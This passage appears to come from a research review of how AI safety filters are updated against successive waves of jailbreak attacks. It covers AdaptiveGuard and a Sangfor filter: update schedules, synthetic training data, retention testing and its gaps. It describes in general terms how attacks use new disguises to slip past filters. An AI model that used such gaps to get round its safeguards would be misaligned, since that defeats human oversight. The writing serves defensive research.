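*Rapid Response* varies how many examples the developer has of each strategy, but it doesn't test a long series of updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does, though few other published studies seem to. It updates a filter after each wave of attacks by training small low-rank additions to the filter's weights. Against some attacks, its filter reached its best detection rate after two updates, compared with four to six for the larger Llama Guard 8B.

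After each update, *AdaptiveGuard* also tests the filter on prompts like those in its original training data. This is a useful test of retention, like measuring an image model's clean accuracy after adaptation. But a filter that had trained on five waves of attacks could pass this test even if it had lost its defence against the first wave.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent filter from the security company Sangfor, where several of them work. It has gone through six rounds of updates in a commercial product. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 training items. About half of these are harmless. When the threat is a new disguise, the harmless items include requests in the same style, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the style itself. The system then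 concentrates the training data on whichever mistake the deployed filter makes more often, missing attacks or refusing harmless requests.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. This is a rare measurement of something close to CAR's grace period in a real product, although the measured time starts only after staff have recognised the threat. The system can automatically find clusters of unusual topics in user traffic, but staff have to find new disguises because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of disguises unreliable.

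Each round continues training from the deployed filter's weights, using the newly generated examples. Ming and colleagues report that the filter kept its general ability to screen requests and, on six new threats, outperformed filters that are never updated, including some several times its size. Whether it retains each earlier defence is a separate question, best measured by testing it on every past threat after every round. The company reports that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers taking over. Ming and colleagues have released nine test sets covering six of the threats, so outside researchers can run the same tests on other filters.
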